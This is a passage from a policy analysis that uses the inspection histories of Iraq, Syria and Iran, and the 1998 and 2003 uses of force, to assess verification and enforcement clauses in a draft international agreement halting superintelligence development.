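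The inspections of 2002 and 2003 tested the one-way rule only in part. Hans Blix recalls in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that he got little intelligence at first, but by January 2003 was getting enough sites that he stopped complaining about the number. The rule had not stopped the flow of intelligence, although American leaders had unusually strong reasons to help at the time. But the tips were poor. Inspectors found something at only three of the many sites they visited on the advice of intelligence agencies, and none of it was related to weapons of mass destruction.

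Inaccurate sources are a simpler explanation than the lack of feedback, which Mathews might have blamed. Blix said that by June 2003 American teams had probably visited the remaining sites on the list and had not found them very helpful either. Nobody knows how the rule would have worked in a country that was hiding a large arsenal.

The two sides also disagreed less than the phrase "one-way" suggests. The panel allowed conversations about a tip, and Blix was willing to describe what he needed. A workable compromise would let inspectors tell an agency whether its tip was right but bar them from handing over recordings, photographs or interviews in return. Even a yes or no reveals something, but it is far less useful to someone planning a bombing than a guard unit's radio traffic.

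### National verification under the draft agreement

Under Article X of the draft agreement, the Coalition Technical Body would rely largely on its members' intelligence services, including their "national technical means" (the satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing that states use to check on one another). Members would promise not to interfere with these systems or hide anything from them. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China for their separate verification efforts. Scher and colleagues think giving an inspectorate an adequate intelligence service of its own would be unprecedented and unnecessary, since governments that fear superintelligence will spy on one another anyway.

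This arrangement improves on UNSCOM in one respect. In 1998 one government kept material that neither the inspectors nor the rest of the Security Council could see. Here two rivals would receive the same files under a published rule, so each would know that the other could read them.

But unfiltered sharing conflicts with what Ekéus found governments wanted. If the CIA told the Technical Body about a suspected data center in China, the Technical Body would have to pass the tip to Beijing, so the CIA would presumably keep its best information to itself. Scher and colleagues mention the "third party rule", under which nobody passes on shared intelligence without permission from the agency that supplied it, but Article X does not include it.

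Whistleblowers would face a greater danger. The same article requires the Technical Body to protect their identities but forbids it to withhold anything from Washington and Beijing. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would be protected only if the first rule took precedence, and even an anonymous report might reveal its author. The article should exempt whistleblowers' reports and national intelligence from automatic sharing, while leaving declarations, sensor readings and inspection results open to both governments. The accused government would then see less of the evidence against it, which is a real drawback but a less serious one than exposing sources.

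Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Bilateral treaties used inspectors sent by the parties 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. However, Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which may be an exception.

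These figures show what governments have agreed to, which may not be what works best. Still, they suggest that mutual inspection suits the United States and China better than it suits everyone else. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate for AI, partly because governments would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. But UNSCOM was also an international body, and its borrowed staff and equipment compromised it.

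An AI inspectorate would be harder to staff than UNSCOM was. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that could not match industry pay might borrow experts from governments, as UNSCOM did. The draft agreement already suggests that the United States and China provide the auditors placed inside high-risk research organizations. A French or Indian laboratory could reasonably suspect these auditors of taking its ideas back to their own countries.

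Data centers hold many secrets unrelated to any violation, including customers' data, companies' model weights and military files. Article VII of the draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, by which Scher and colleagues mean military and intelligence data centers. They concede that unequal treatment might look unfair. Reduced access would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it, the same difficulty that Iraq's "sensitive" sites caused.

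Some checks reveal much less of the owner's information than others. To repeat a declared computation, inspectors may need the owner's code and data. They can check that chips are connected by slow cables without reading any files. Slow cables would let the owner run a finished model but hinder training, which needs much faster connections between chips with the algorithms of 2025. This check would work only until somebody found a way to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts research into distributed training.

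Inspectors would also have to be sure that their instruments did nothing besides monitor compliance. American technicians were allegedly able to hide antennas in UNSCOM's camera system because they both installed and ran it. Under an AI moratorium, American and Chinese engineers could examine each device together before it went into a data center, and other host countries could choose a few devices at random to take apart.

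Those countries would still have reason to worry about who received the readings. The draft would give two governments the location and size of every declared cluster, and Article XII would let them attack a country they believed to be building a superintelligence. The register would reveal most about the smaller clusters, which a worried government would be most tempted not to declare.

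## Answering a refusal with force

Iraq broke off cooperation with the inspectors in stages between August and October 1998, and in December the United States and Britain bombed it. The bombing may have discouraged Iraq from rebuilding its weapons, but no inspectors worked there under the disarmament resolutions for almost four years afterward. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for Article XII of the draft agreement, which would authorize attacks on AI projects.

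### The breakdown of 1998

On 3 August 1998 Butler met Tariq Aziz in Baghdad to discuss how to finish UNSCOM's work. Aziz demanded that Butler tell the Security Council that Iraq had disarmed. Butler refused, and two days later Iraq suspended inspections but let UNSCOM keep monitoring plants it already knew about. Iraq wanted the Council to lift the oil embargo, reorganize UNSCOM and move it from New York to Europe.

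The Council responded mildly at first. On 9 September it unanimously condemned the suspension and stopped its regular reviews of sanctions, but it did not threaten force. It also offered a "comprehensive review" of Iraq's record once cooperation resumed. Iraq wanted that review to lead to the end of the embargo under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687. On 30 October the Council set out terms for the review that did not promise this, and the next day Iraq halted all of UNSCOM's work, including the monitoring.

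On 5 November the Council unanimously called this a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687, again without an explicit threat. The United States and Britain prepared to attack, and Butler withdrew his staff on 11 November. Three days later, American aircraft were in the air when Aziz wrote to Annan that Iraq would resume cooperation. President Clinton called off the strike and, after Iraq had clarified some ambiguous wording, accepted the offer. The inspectors returned within days. Washington and London said that if Iraq broke its word, they would strike without further warning.

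Butler reported on 15 December that most inspections of monitored sites had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation, but that Iraq had withheld documents and blocked a search of a Baath Party office, and that UNSCOM had made no progress on disarmament. The IAEA reported at the same time that Iraq had given IAEA inspectors the cooperation they needed. The two findings are compatible, since UNSCOM had far more unanswered questions and was asking Iraq for more. But they meant that the decision to bomb rested on Butler's judgment of how much cooperation was enough, and Russia and China thought that judgment biased.

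Butler pulled the inspectors out overnight, after an American diplomat advised him to consider their safety. The bombing began on 16 December while the Security Council was still discussing his report.

Iraq took back its October refusal in November, before the air strikes began, though the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the refusal triggered them. The strikes punished Iraq for cooperating incompletely while it was admitting inspectors. Incomplete cooperation is much harder to judge than a refusal to let inspectors in.

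### What Desert Fox achieved

Clinton said the mission was to attack Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its capacity to threaten its neighbors. Over four days, American and British forces fired more than 400 cruise missiles, flew about 650 sorties and attacked about 100 targets. Roughly a third of the targets were air defenses, and only about a dozen were sites for making or developing banned weapons and missiles. Most of the rest were command posts, airfields, and buildings used by the Republican Guard and the security services, which UNSCOM suspected of hiding documents. An oil refinery near Basra was also a target.

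US Defense Secretary William Cohen estimated that the attack had set back Iraq's missile program by at least a year. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, put it at one to two years. The effect on chemical and biological work was harder to estimate. Planners had avoided plants where an explosion might release poison, and they could bomb only the sites they knew about.

After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear program. The journalist Thomas Ricks argued in *Fiasco*, his 2006 history of the Iraq war, that Desert Fox had been more effective than people realized at the time. This is plausible, because the strikes gave Iraqi leaders reason to expect another attack if they rebuilt. But Iraq and the inspectors had already destroyed most of the arsenal before 1998, and the embargo still made it hard to import equipment.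 The missile program also weakens his argument, because Iraq rebuilt most visibly in the one area where American officials had claimed a measurable setback. By early 2003, it had built missiles that could fly beyond the 150-kilometer limit.

The case against Desert Fox is that it ended UNSCOM's inspections. UNSCOM might not have lasted much longer anyway, since Iraq had already effectively expelled it that autumn. But the attack ended what remained of the inspections and gave Iraq no reason to let the inspectors back. Schelling observed that a threat meant to compel someone to act often requires punishing them until they do. Clinton had planned a short campaign, partly to avoid bombing through Ramadan, and he ended it after four days without first requiring Iraq to readmit the inspectors. By then Iraq had already absorbed the punishment and could keep the inspectors out with little further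 harm to itself.

Both judgments could be right. The bombing may have made Iraq more cautious about rebuilding, but it also drove out the inspectors who could have confirmed this.

### Syria, 2013 to 2026

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States prepared to strike President Bashar al-Assad's forces. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) recounts that Syria, under pressure from Russia and the United States, then joined the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and agreed to give up its chemical weapons to avoid the air strikes.

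Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). By the summer of 2014, in the middle of a civil war, international teams had removed or overseen the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The United States got this result without attacking Syria. Syria's main protector on the Security Council also wanted the deal, which gave the United States help it had often lacked over Iraq.

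But the declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, although Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin three years earlier. Assad's forces also used chlorine, but those attacks are weaker evidence of a false declaration, because governments do not have to declare ordinary civilian supplies of chlorine. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in response to the 2017 attack. In April 2018, after another chemical attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites linked to the weapons program. Neither strike led Syria to submit a declaration the OPCW could accept.

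The OPCW learned much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 its inspectors, working with the new government, found undeclared weapons at several sites. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, reports in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that they found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing it. According to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a UN official told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta. Syria's representative said at the same meeting that his government had arranged 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame.

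In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. In early November a team identified what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

The 2013 threat therefore removed a very large stockpile but did not produce an honest account of what remained. Outsiders got a more honest account only from a later government that had no interest in protecting Assad's secrets. This is awkward for a coalition that promises not to change regimes, as it would under the draft agreement, because it suggests that some secrets will stay hidden as long as the government that hid them stays in power.

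### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, according to a Reuters story in Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack nine days later. In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. It cited safety concerns and complained that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

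The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. But in November 2026 the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors, and nobody outside Iran could say where its highly enriched uranium was, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, another Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Before the strikes, the IAEA had put the stock at about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as roughly enough for one bomb, so if Iran still has the stock and enriches it further, it could make about ten. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

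The agency and its members have spent months trying to get back in:

- In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)).
- In August Iran's atomic chief said inspectors could not visit damaged sites without an agreed protocol for inspections in wartime (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)).
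- On 9 September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action there (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)).
- Later that month President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

During the autumn, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

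Iran gives two reasons for keeping the inspectors out. Its ambassador told the IAEA board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi has repeatedly said there is no technical obstacle. Iran's better argument is that nobody can guarantee that the United States, which sits on the board and would see what inspectors found, would not use the information to choose new targets. That fear is plausible, since the United States has been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the war has included attacks on nuclear facilities, while Reuters says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025.

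A government hiding uranium would make the same argument, but Iran has reason to think that admitting inspectors would hardly lower its chance of being attacked (p0 in the earlier inequality) and might make an attack more accurate. More threats can do little to change that, though a believable promise not to attack while inspectors were working might do more.

### Threats and strikes compared

After both Desert Fox and the strikes of June 2025, inspectors lost access to the key sites for well over a year. The threats of November 1998 and 2013, which the United States did not carry out at the time, got inspectors in. These cases might seem to show that threatening force gets inspectors in and using it keeps them out.

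The evidence is too thin to conclude that bombing a country ends its cooperation with inspectors. Governments tend to bomb after threats have failed, so the countries they bomb are likely to be the most stubborn ones. Syria continued to deal with the OPCW, though dishonestly, after the strikes of 2017 and 2018. Iraq let UNSCOM's flights resume after air strikes in January 1993. The inspectors wanted a specific, minor concession then, and the allies could keep bombing until they got it. In December 1998, the attackers made no demand that Iraq could meet to stop the bombing.

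Force or the threat of it sometimes got inspectors into sites, but it did not produce a complete declaration in Iraq, Syria or Iran. Iraq filed false declarations under threat for years, the declaration Syria filed to avoid an air strike was also false, and Iran has sent the IAEA no updated account of its nuclear material since being bombed. Even where a threat had secured access, an AI inspectorate would have to find things for itself rather than rely on what it was told.

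All three countries were also much weaker than the United States, and none had a nuclear weapon. Their experience gives some idea of how a coalition might treat a small state with a hidden data center, but very little idea of how China would respond to an American ultimatum, or the United States to a Chinese one.

### Desert Fox under the rules of Article XII

Article XII is considerably more careful than American policy was in 1998. The table compares its conditions with what happened in Desert Fox.

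| Condition in Article XII | Desert Fox |
|---|---|
| Credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence, or is about to | Not met in the equivalent sense. Butler reported obstruction, but he had not caught Iraq making banned weapons. |
| Last resort, after steps such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council | Largely met. Iraq had been under embargo for eight years, though the attack began before the Council had finished discussing Butler's report. |
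| Necessary and proportionate, with as little harm to civilians as is practical | Doubtful. Only about a dozen of some 100 targets were weapons sites. |
| No regime change or broader military objectives | Not met. The stated aims included weakening Iraq's forces, and US policy was to remove Saddam Hussein. |
| A public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping | Partly met. Clinton explained the purpose on television but gave no condition that Iraq could satisfy. |
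| No reprisals or sanctions by other members | Not met. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London. |
| Review by the Executive Council | Not met. The Security Council never ruled on the attack, and the United States and Britain could have vetoed a condemnation. |

Article XII lists the articles whose violation can justify an attack. Article X, which covers challenge inspections, is not among them, so locking out a challenge inspection would not by itself give grounds for an attack. Desert Fox, a bombing over inspections, is therefore an odd precedent for Article XII, which would probably not have allowed it.

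A government that wanted to attack could argue that refusing inspectors is itself credible evidence of a secret project. The draft does not define "credible evidence", and each member may act on its own reading. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could also recommend Protective Actions under Article XI, but only if the United States and China agreed.

It is sensible not to attack a country merely for refusing an inspection, but this makes refusal attractive to a government with something to hide, because it stops inspectors from collecting the evidence that would justify an attack. The draft needs a penalty for refusal that falls well short of war and starts automatically. Article VII similarly requires owners to switch off declared chips if the Technical Body cannot verify what the chips are doing. The coalition could extend this rule by requiring a country that refuses a challenge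 inspection to shut down some of its registered clusters until inspectors are inside. The shutdown would hurt the country, and the coalition could reverse it within hours of the country complying.

The rules on stopping have a different weakness. An attack must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, once it verifies that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or once the attacker decides that the threat is over. The first two would usually require people on the ground. If the country under attack shut out inspectors, as Iran did, the coalition could not confirm either one, and the attacker would have to choose between declaring the threat over and continuing to bomb. Article XII could reduce this problem by requiring every public statement to include an offer to stop when inspectors are admitted, which Iraq did not have in December 1998.

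Read literally, the ban on reprisals would also bind a member under attack. No government is likely to accept the destruction of its data centers because of a clause it signed, and a country outside the agreement would not have signed it. The ban could be more useful for keeping third countries out of a conflict. In 1998, Russia recalled its ambassadors, and its parliament also postponed a vote on ratifying START II, a treaty to cut nuclear weapons. If China promised in advance not to retaliate for a limited American strike on a third country's data center, and the United States promised the same for a Chinese strike, those promises could prevent a much larger crisis.

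### Who would enforce the limits

A member accused of misusing Protective Actions would have the usual five days to explain itself, which is longer than the entire four-day Desert Fox bombing campaign. The complaint could then go to the Executive Council, which could call for sanctions or demand that the offender give up chips. But the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, so the limits would constrain smaller members much more than the two countries most able to carry out a large attack.

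In practice, each of the two would hold back mainly for fear of how the other might react. That fear would do little for a country that neither wanted to protect.

The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many lawyers would extend this right to cover an imminent attack, but far fewer would include a research project that might become dangerous later. Scher and colleagues would have to persuade the others that superintelligence is different. Members can promise not to object to strikes on one another, but they cannot waive the rights of a country that never joined. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, they could at least cite a series of Security Council resolutions, although Russia and China denied that these authorized the bombing.

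### Why state the threat openly

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They made theirs explicit because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone can see what a violation would lead to. Being explicit also let them specify the threat's limits.

The second reason is persuasive. Governments that fear superintelligence will consider attacking whether or not a treaty mentions it. If the treaty prohibits regime change and requires a public explanation, other countries can at least hold them to those terms.

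The Iraqi record gives the first reason less support. In September and November 1998 the Security Council condemned Iraq without threatening it, and Iraq did not give way. It backed down on 14 November, when the attack was under way, although no resolution had spelled out the consequences. Iraqi leaders seem to have responded more to aircraft than to resolutions. A written threat would need the same visible readiness behind it, which would be expensive to maintain over a halt that might last decades.

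Deterrence also fails against a country that can hit back. Members could withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice, but during that time they would have to surrender their chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, and point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. A government that expected to face Article XII would have a strong reason to get nuclear weapons first.

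## Placing an army behind the inspectors: the 2002 plan and the war of 2003

By the summer of 2002, no inspectors had worked in Iraq under the disarmament resolutions for three and a half years, and President George W. Bush's administration was threatening to overthrow Saddam Hussein. That August, Mathews and her colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment proposed sending the inspectors back, backed by an army. Within seven months, an army was on Iraq's border and inspectors were entering almost any site they chose, but the United States still invaded.

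### The Inspections Implementation Force

Charles Boyd, a retired US Air Force general, designed the military side of the plan in the Carnegie collection. The Security Council would create an Inspections Implementation Force and station it around Iraq. Boyd outlined an armored cavalry regiment on the Jordanian border, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Ekéus, who contributed a chapter, called for 50,000 troops. Penketh (2002), in *Armed troops should back inspectors*, reported that Ekéus had doubted the idea until he discussed its feasibility with Boyd.

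The inspectors' civilian chairman would choose each site and the time and length of each visit without asking the Council. The Council could dismiss him but was not to interfere with his decisions in the field. He would also decide whether troops should come along. Boyd thought perhaps most visits would not need a large escort, and that soldiers could spoil the atmosphere inspectors wanted. At a site Iraq was likely to defend, however, the escort had to be "utterly intimidating". The chairman could also pull his inspectors out and have aircraft destroy the site.

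Before an escorted inspection, the force's commander would order Iraqi aircraft in the surrounding region to stay on the ground and Iraqi troops there to stay where they were. These no-fly and no-drive zones were meant to stop Iraq from moving equipment while inspectors waited, as it had in the 1990s. The force would attack any unit that broke the ban, along with the base it came from. But announcing a zone would warn Iraq that inspectors were coming, so the zone had to be large enough to conceal which site they planned to inspect. Boyd asked for enough aircraft to cover two-thirds of the country for up to 24 hours, two to three times the number patrolling the existing no-fly zones.

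The plan set no deadline, because a fixed date would have rewarded Iraq for stalling. Boyd expected the disarmament phase to take less than two years. Most of the troops could then leave while monitoring continued. Iraq would pay for the force. If Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States would be free to invade, with or without allies.

### A promise and a united Council

Mathews argued that success depended on two conditions. First, the United States had to promise not to attack while inspections were working, or Iraq would have every reason to keep whatever weapons it had for the coming war. At a hearing on 19 September, recorded in the House Committee on International Relations' *U.S. Policy Toward Iraq* (2002), she said that without this promise an armed inspection force would be "nothing more than a Trojan horse for invasion".

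She did not ask Washington to stop wanting a new government in Baghdad. She said it had wanted one in Cuba for more than forty years without acting on the wish. In fact, the United States had sponsored a failed invasion there in 1961. The next year it promised not to invade, as part of the deal that removed Soviet missiles from the island, and it did not invade again. That supports her argument that a government can keep such a promise while remaining hostile, but Cuba had Soviet protection and Iraq had no comparable protector.

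The second condition was that the five permanent members of the Security Council stay united. Mathews thought American threats would help keep them united. France, Russia and China wanted the Council to control any use of force, and Britain sympathized. To keep that control, they had to agree to a resolution strong enough to satisfy Washington. This reasoning held only while they believed such a resolution would restrain the United States.

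Boyd faced a similar difficulty with the force. It had to be small and multinational enough not to look like an invasion army, yet able to become one quickly. He wanted supplies in place for many more troops and no essential task left to foreign contingents, in case their governments refused to join an invasion. These preparations made the threat more believable, but they also made the promise less believable, because an Iraqi general looking at the depots could reasonably have concluded that the foreign contingents were there for show.

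Mathews and Boyd also worded the promise differently. Hers would have depended on Iraq's compliance with the inspections, while his would have depended on compliance with all the Council's disarmament resolutions and the ceasefire terms. A government that let inspectors in everywhere but filed an incomplete declaration would arguably have been safe under her version but not his.

### Objections in Congress

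Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, told the House Committee on International Relations that troops would not solve the main problem, which was knowing where to look in a country the size of France. He said that if Saddam Hussein hid his weapons well enough, he would never need to block an inspection. The inspectors would find nothing, Iraq would say it was time for them to leave, and support for the inspections would run out while he kept his weapons.

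Mathews replied that UNSCOM had started with almost no information and had still uncovered all of Iraq's programs. It had found the biological one, she said, "not because of defection but because of their own inspections". James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, answered that Hussein Kamel and other defectors had contributed a great deal. Both had a point, since Iraq had admitted to the program before Kamel fled but did not admit to the filled weapons until afterward. Mathews's reply showed that inspectors could find hidden programs, but it did not address Perle's point about how they would know when they had found everything.

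Woolsey thought the best sources would be Iraqi scientists, who could speak freely only if the inspectors took them and their families out of the country. He could not imagine Saddam Hussein's government allowing that. He also argued that a brigade surrounded by the Republican Guard would in effect be a hostage, as UN peacekeepers in Bosnia had been in the early 1990s. This objection was weaker, because Boyd meant to keep most of the force outside Iraq and send in escorts for particular visits. Boyd answered that every option carried risk. He thought the most dangerous moment would come when an invasion force was assembling, because a government about to be overthrown would have no reason to hold back its chemical weapons.

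Gary Ackerman, a Democrat from New York, asked exactly what would trigger an invasion and whether the first delay would be enough. He offered to bet $50,000 that there would be a delay. Boyd said that the United States would invade "as soon as the effective process of inspection and disarmament is obstructed", but he did not say how long a delay would count as obstruction.

This was probably the weakest part of the design, because Iraq had gained most in the 1990s from short delays, and few governments would have supported an invasion over one. The plan did include smaller punishments, such as bombing the disputed site, but that would also destroy the evidence inside.

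Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, found the proposal "intellectually appealing" but thought the Security Council would never hand such power to an American commander. Lantos, Perle and Woolsey thought the weapons could not be dealt with separately from the ruler. Nobody on the panel suggested that Iraq might have few weapons left. When a congressman said the arsenal would prove worse than intelligence estimates, Perle and Woolsey agreed and Boyd guessed the same. Mathews was less sure but believed Iraq had rebuilt a good deal of what it had in 1998. The plan therefore dealt with a government that hid its weapons or obstructed the search, and had much less to offer a government that had no weapons but could not prove it.

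Support for new inspections also came from people with opposite aims. *Iraq: The Snare of Inspections*, an October 2002 article in the magazine Commentary, observed that some advocates of war wanted inspections because they expected the inspections to fail and provide a trigger for war. Boyd himself told the committee that a failed attempt would be "a legitimizing mechanism" for an invasion. Clawson (2002), in *WMD Inspections in Iraq*, worried that debate would narrow to the concessions needed to win Saddam Hussein's cooperation. Opponents of war were suspicious too, and at a briefing that autumn the Arms Control Association, which favored strengthened inspections, noted that many people thought the administration wanted a tough new resolution mainly as a pretext for attack.

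### Sixteen weeks of inspections

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, demanded a new declaration within 30 days and warned of "serious consequences". It also removed the special rules for presidential sites and let inspectors take Iraqis abroad for interviews, along with their families. Cirincione and colleagues wrote in January 2003 that the core of the Carnegie approach was now in force. The threat was in place, but much of the rest of the approach was missing.

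| Element | Carnegie plan | November 2002 to March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | A multinational force under the Security Council | An American-led buildup under national command |
| Escorts | Soldiers whenever the chief inspector wanted them | None |
| Movement near a site | The force bans it and attacks violators | Inspectors can ban it but have no troops to enforce the ban |
| Choice of sites | The chief inspector | The heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA |
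| American promise | No attack while inspections work | No formal promise |
| Time allowed | No deadline, but probably under two years | No final date in the resolution; inspections end after 16 weeks |
| Reason for invading | Obstruction of inspections | The United States judges that Iraq has failed to disarm |

Inspections resumed on 27 November. On 7 December Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), it largely repeated earlier declarations and maintained that Iraq had no banned weapons capabilities. On 19 December UNMOVIC and the IAEA told the Council that the declaration was incomplete.

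Access was far better than in the 1990s. In its report at the end of February, UNMOVIC (2003) wrote that Iraq had provided access promptly in virtually all cases. It had made every visit without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any in advance. By the time inspections ended, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Together they averaged almost nine inspections a day, and 115 of the sites were new to them.

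Other parts of the operation started slowly. The inspectors made their first helicopter flight on 5 January, and the United States did not begin sharing intelligence until that month. Surveillance planes began flying for UNMOVIC in mid-February, after Iraq dropped its conditions. UNMOVIC asked for private interviews with 54 scientists and got 14. On 7 March Blix was still planning to request the interviews abroad that Woolsey had considered essential.

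The inspectors found some banned items, including 14 empty rocket warheads for chemical weapons and 231 missile engines. Advocates of war could treat each find as proof that Iraq was cheating, but Cirincione and colleagues pointed out that it could equally show the inspections were succeeding, since the purpose of inspections was to find weapons.

Iraq's clearest concession was to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles. It had declared that the missile exceeded the 150-kilometer limit in 13 test flights, by as much as 33 kilometers, but argued that it was permitted. An international panel of experts disagreed, and on 1 March Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Council on 7 March (*Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, 2003). The inspectors' joint statement of 17 March (IAEA, 2003) gave the total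 destroyed as 72 missiles and 47 warheads. *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) later gave the count as 50 of the 75 missiles that Iraq had declared as deployed. The figures may be compatible if the higher one includes missiles that were not deployed. By either count the work was unfinished, and 98% of the engines were still intact.

On 7 March Blix said Iraq had taken more initiatives since the end of January, after a period of "somewhat reluctant cooperation". He would not call this the "immediate" cooperation that Resolution 1441 demanded. He said resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq helped and outside pressure continued. According to the United Nations, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the same meeting that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons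 program. UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reported that he had said in February that intrusive inspections could establish whether a country had such a program even without its full cooperation.

The United States, Britain and Spain were meanwhile seeking a second resolution, which would have declared that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. On 7 March they proposed giving Iraq until 17 March. France threatened a veto, and the sponsors lacked the nine votes they needed anyway. On 17 March they abandoned the resolution without a vote. That evening Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, so disarmament alone would no longer prevent an attack. The inspectors left the next day, and the war began on 19 March.

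### Why the inspections ended in war

One explanation is that the threat was working and the United States cut the process short. Iraq had opened its palaces, dropped its conditions on surveillance flights and begun destroying missiles it wanted to keep. Blix thought the good access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". But in June he reported that neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the list of items unaccounted for. The threat had changed Iraq's behavior, though nobody can know whether a few more months would have produced answers that satisfied the Council.

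A second explanation is that the army could not wait. Cirincione and colleagues wrote in January that "the demands of a war force the pace". From March onward, rising heat would make it increasingly hard for soldiers to fight in chemical protection suits. Units waiting in the desert would lose readiness, and reservists' families would suffer. They estimated that the inspections needed roughly another year, but the military timetable pointed to an attack that winter.

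They argued that waiting would cost "a tiny fraction" of what a war would, but the figures they cited do not support this. Keeping 150,000 troops in the Gulf cost about $1 billion a week by some estimates, or $52 billion a year. Estimates of a war's direct costs ranged from $40 billion to $200 billion. Waiting could still have been the better choice, since a war would also bring deaths and an occupation costing tens of billions of dollars a year. But waiting was expensive enough to put pressure on any president. The 50,000 troops that Ekéus had in mind might have cost about a third as much, if costs were proportional to troop numbers. A smaller force could have waited longer, though it would have needed reinforcements before it could invade.

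Military pressure explains the timing of the invasion better than the decision to invade. The United States could have rotated its troops and waited until autumn if it had thought the inspections worth continuing. The third explanation is that its leaders did not think so because they had already chosen war.

Historians disagree about this, largely because they disagree about the war's purpose. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. The "security school", led by Melvyn Leffler, holds that after the 11 September 2001 attacks the administration sincerely feared that Iraq might pass weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. The "hegemony school" holds that the main aim was to preserve and extend American dominance. Some of its members, such as Ahsan Butt, think Washington wanted to restore its reputation for overwhelming power by crushing a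 weak enemy. Others, such as Stephen Walt and Patrick Porter, stress the ambition to spread democracy. Stieb suggests that the hegemony school better explains why the United States chose Iraq, while the security school better explains why it acted when it did.

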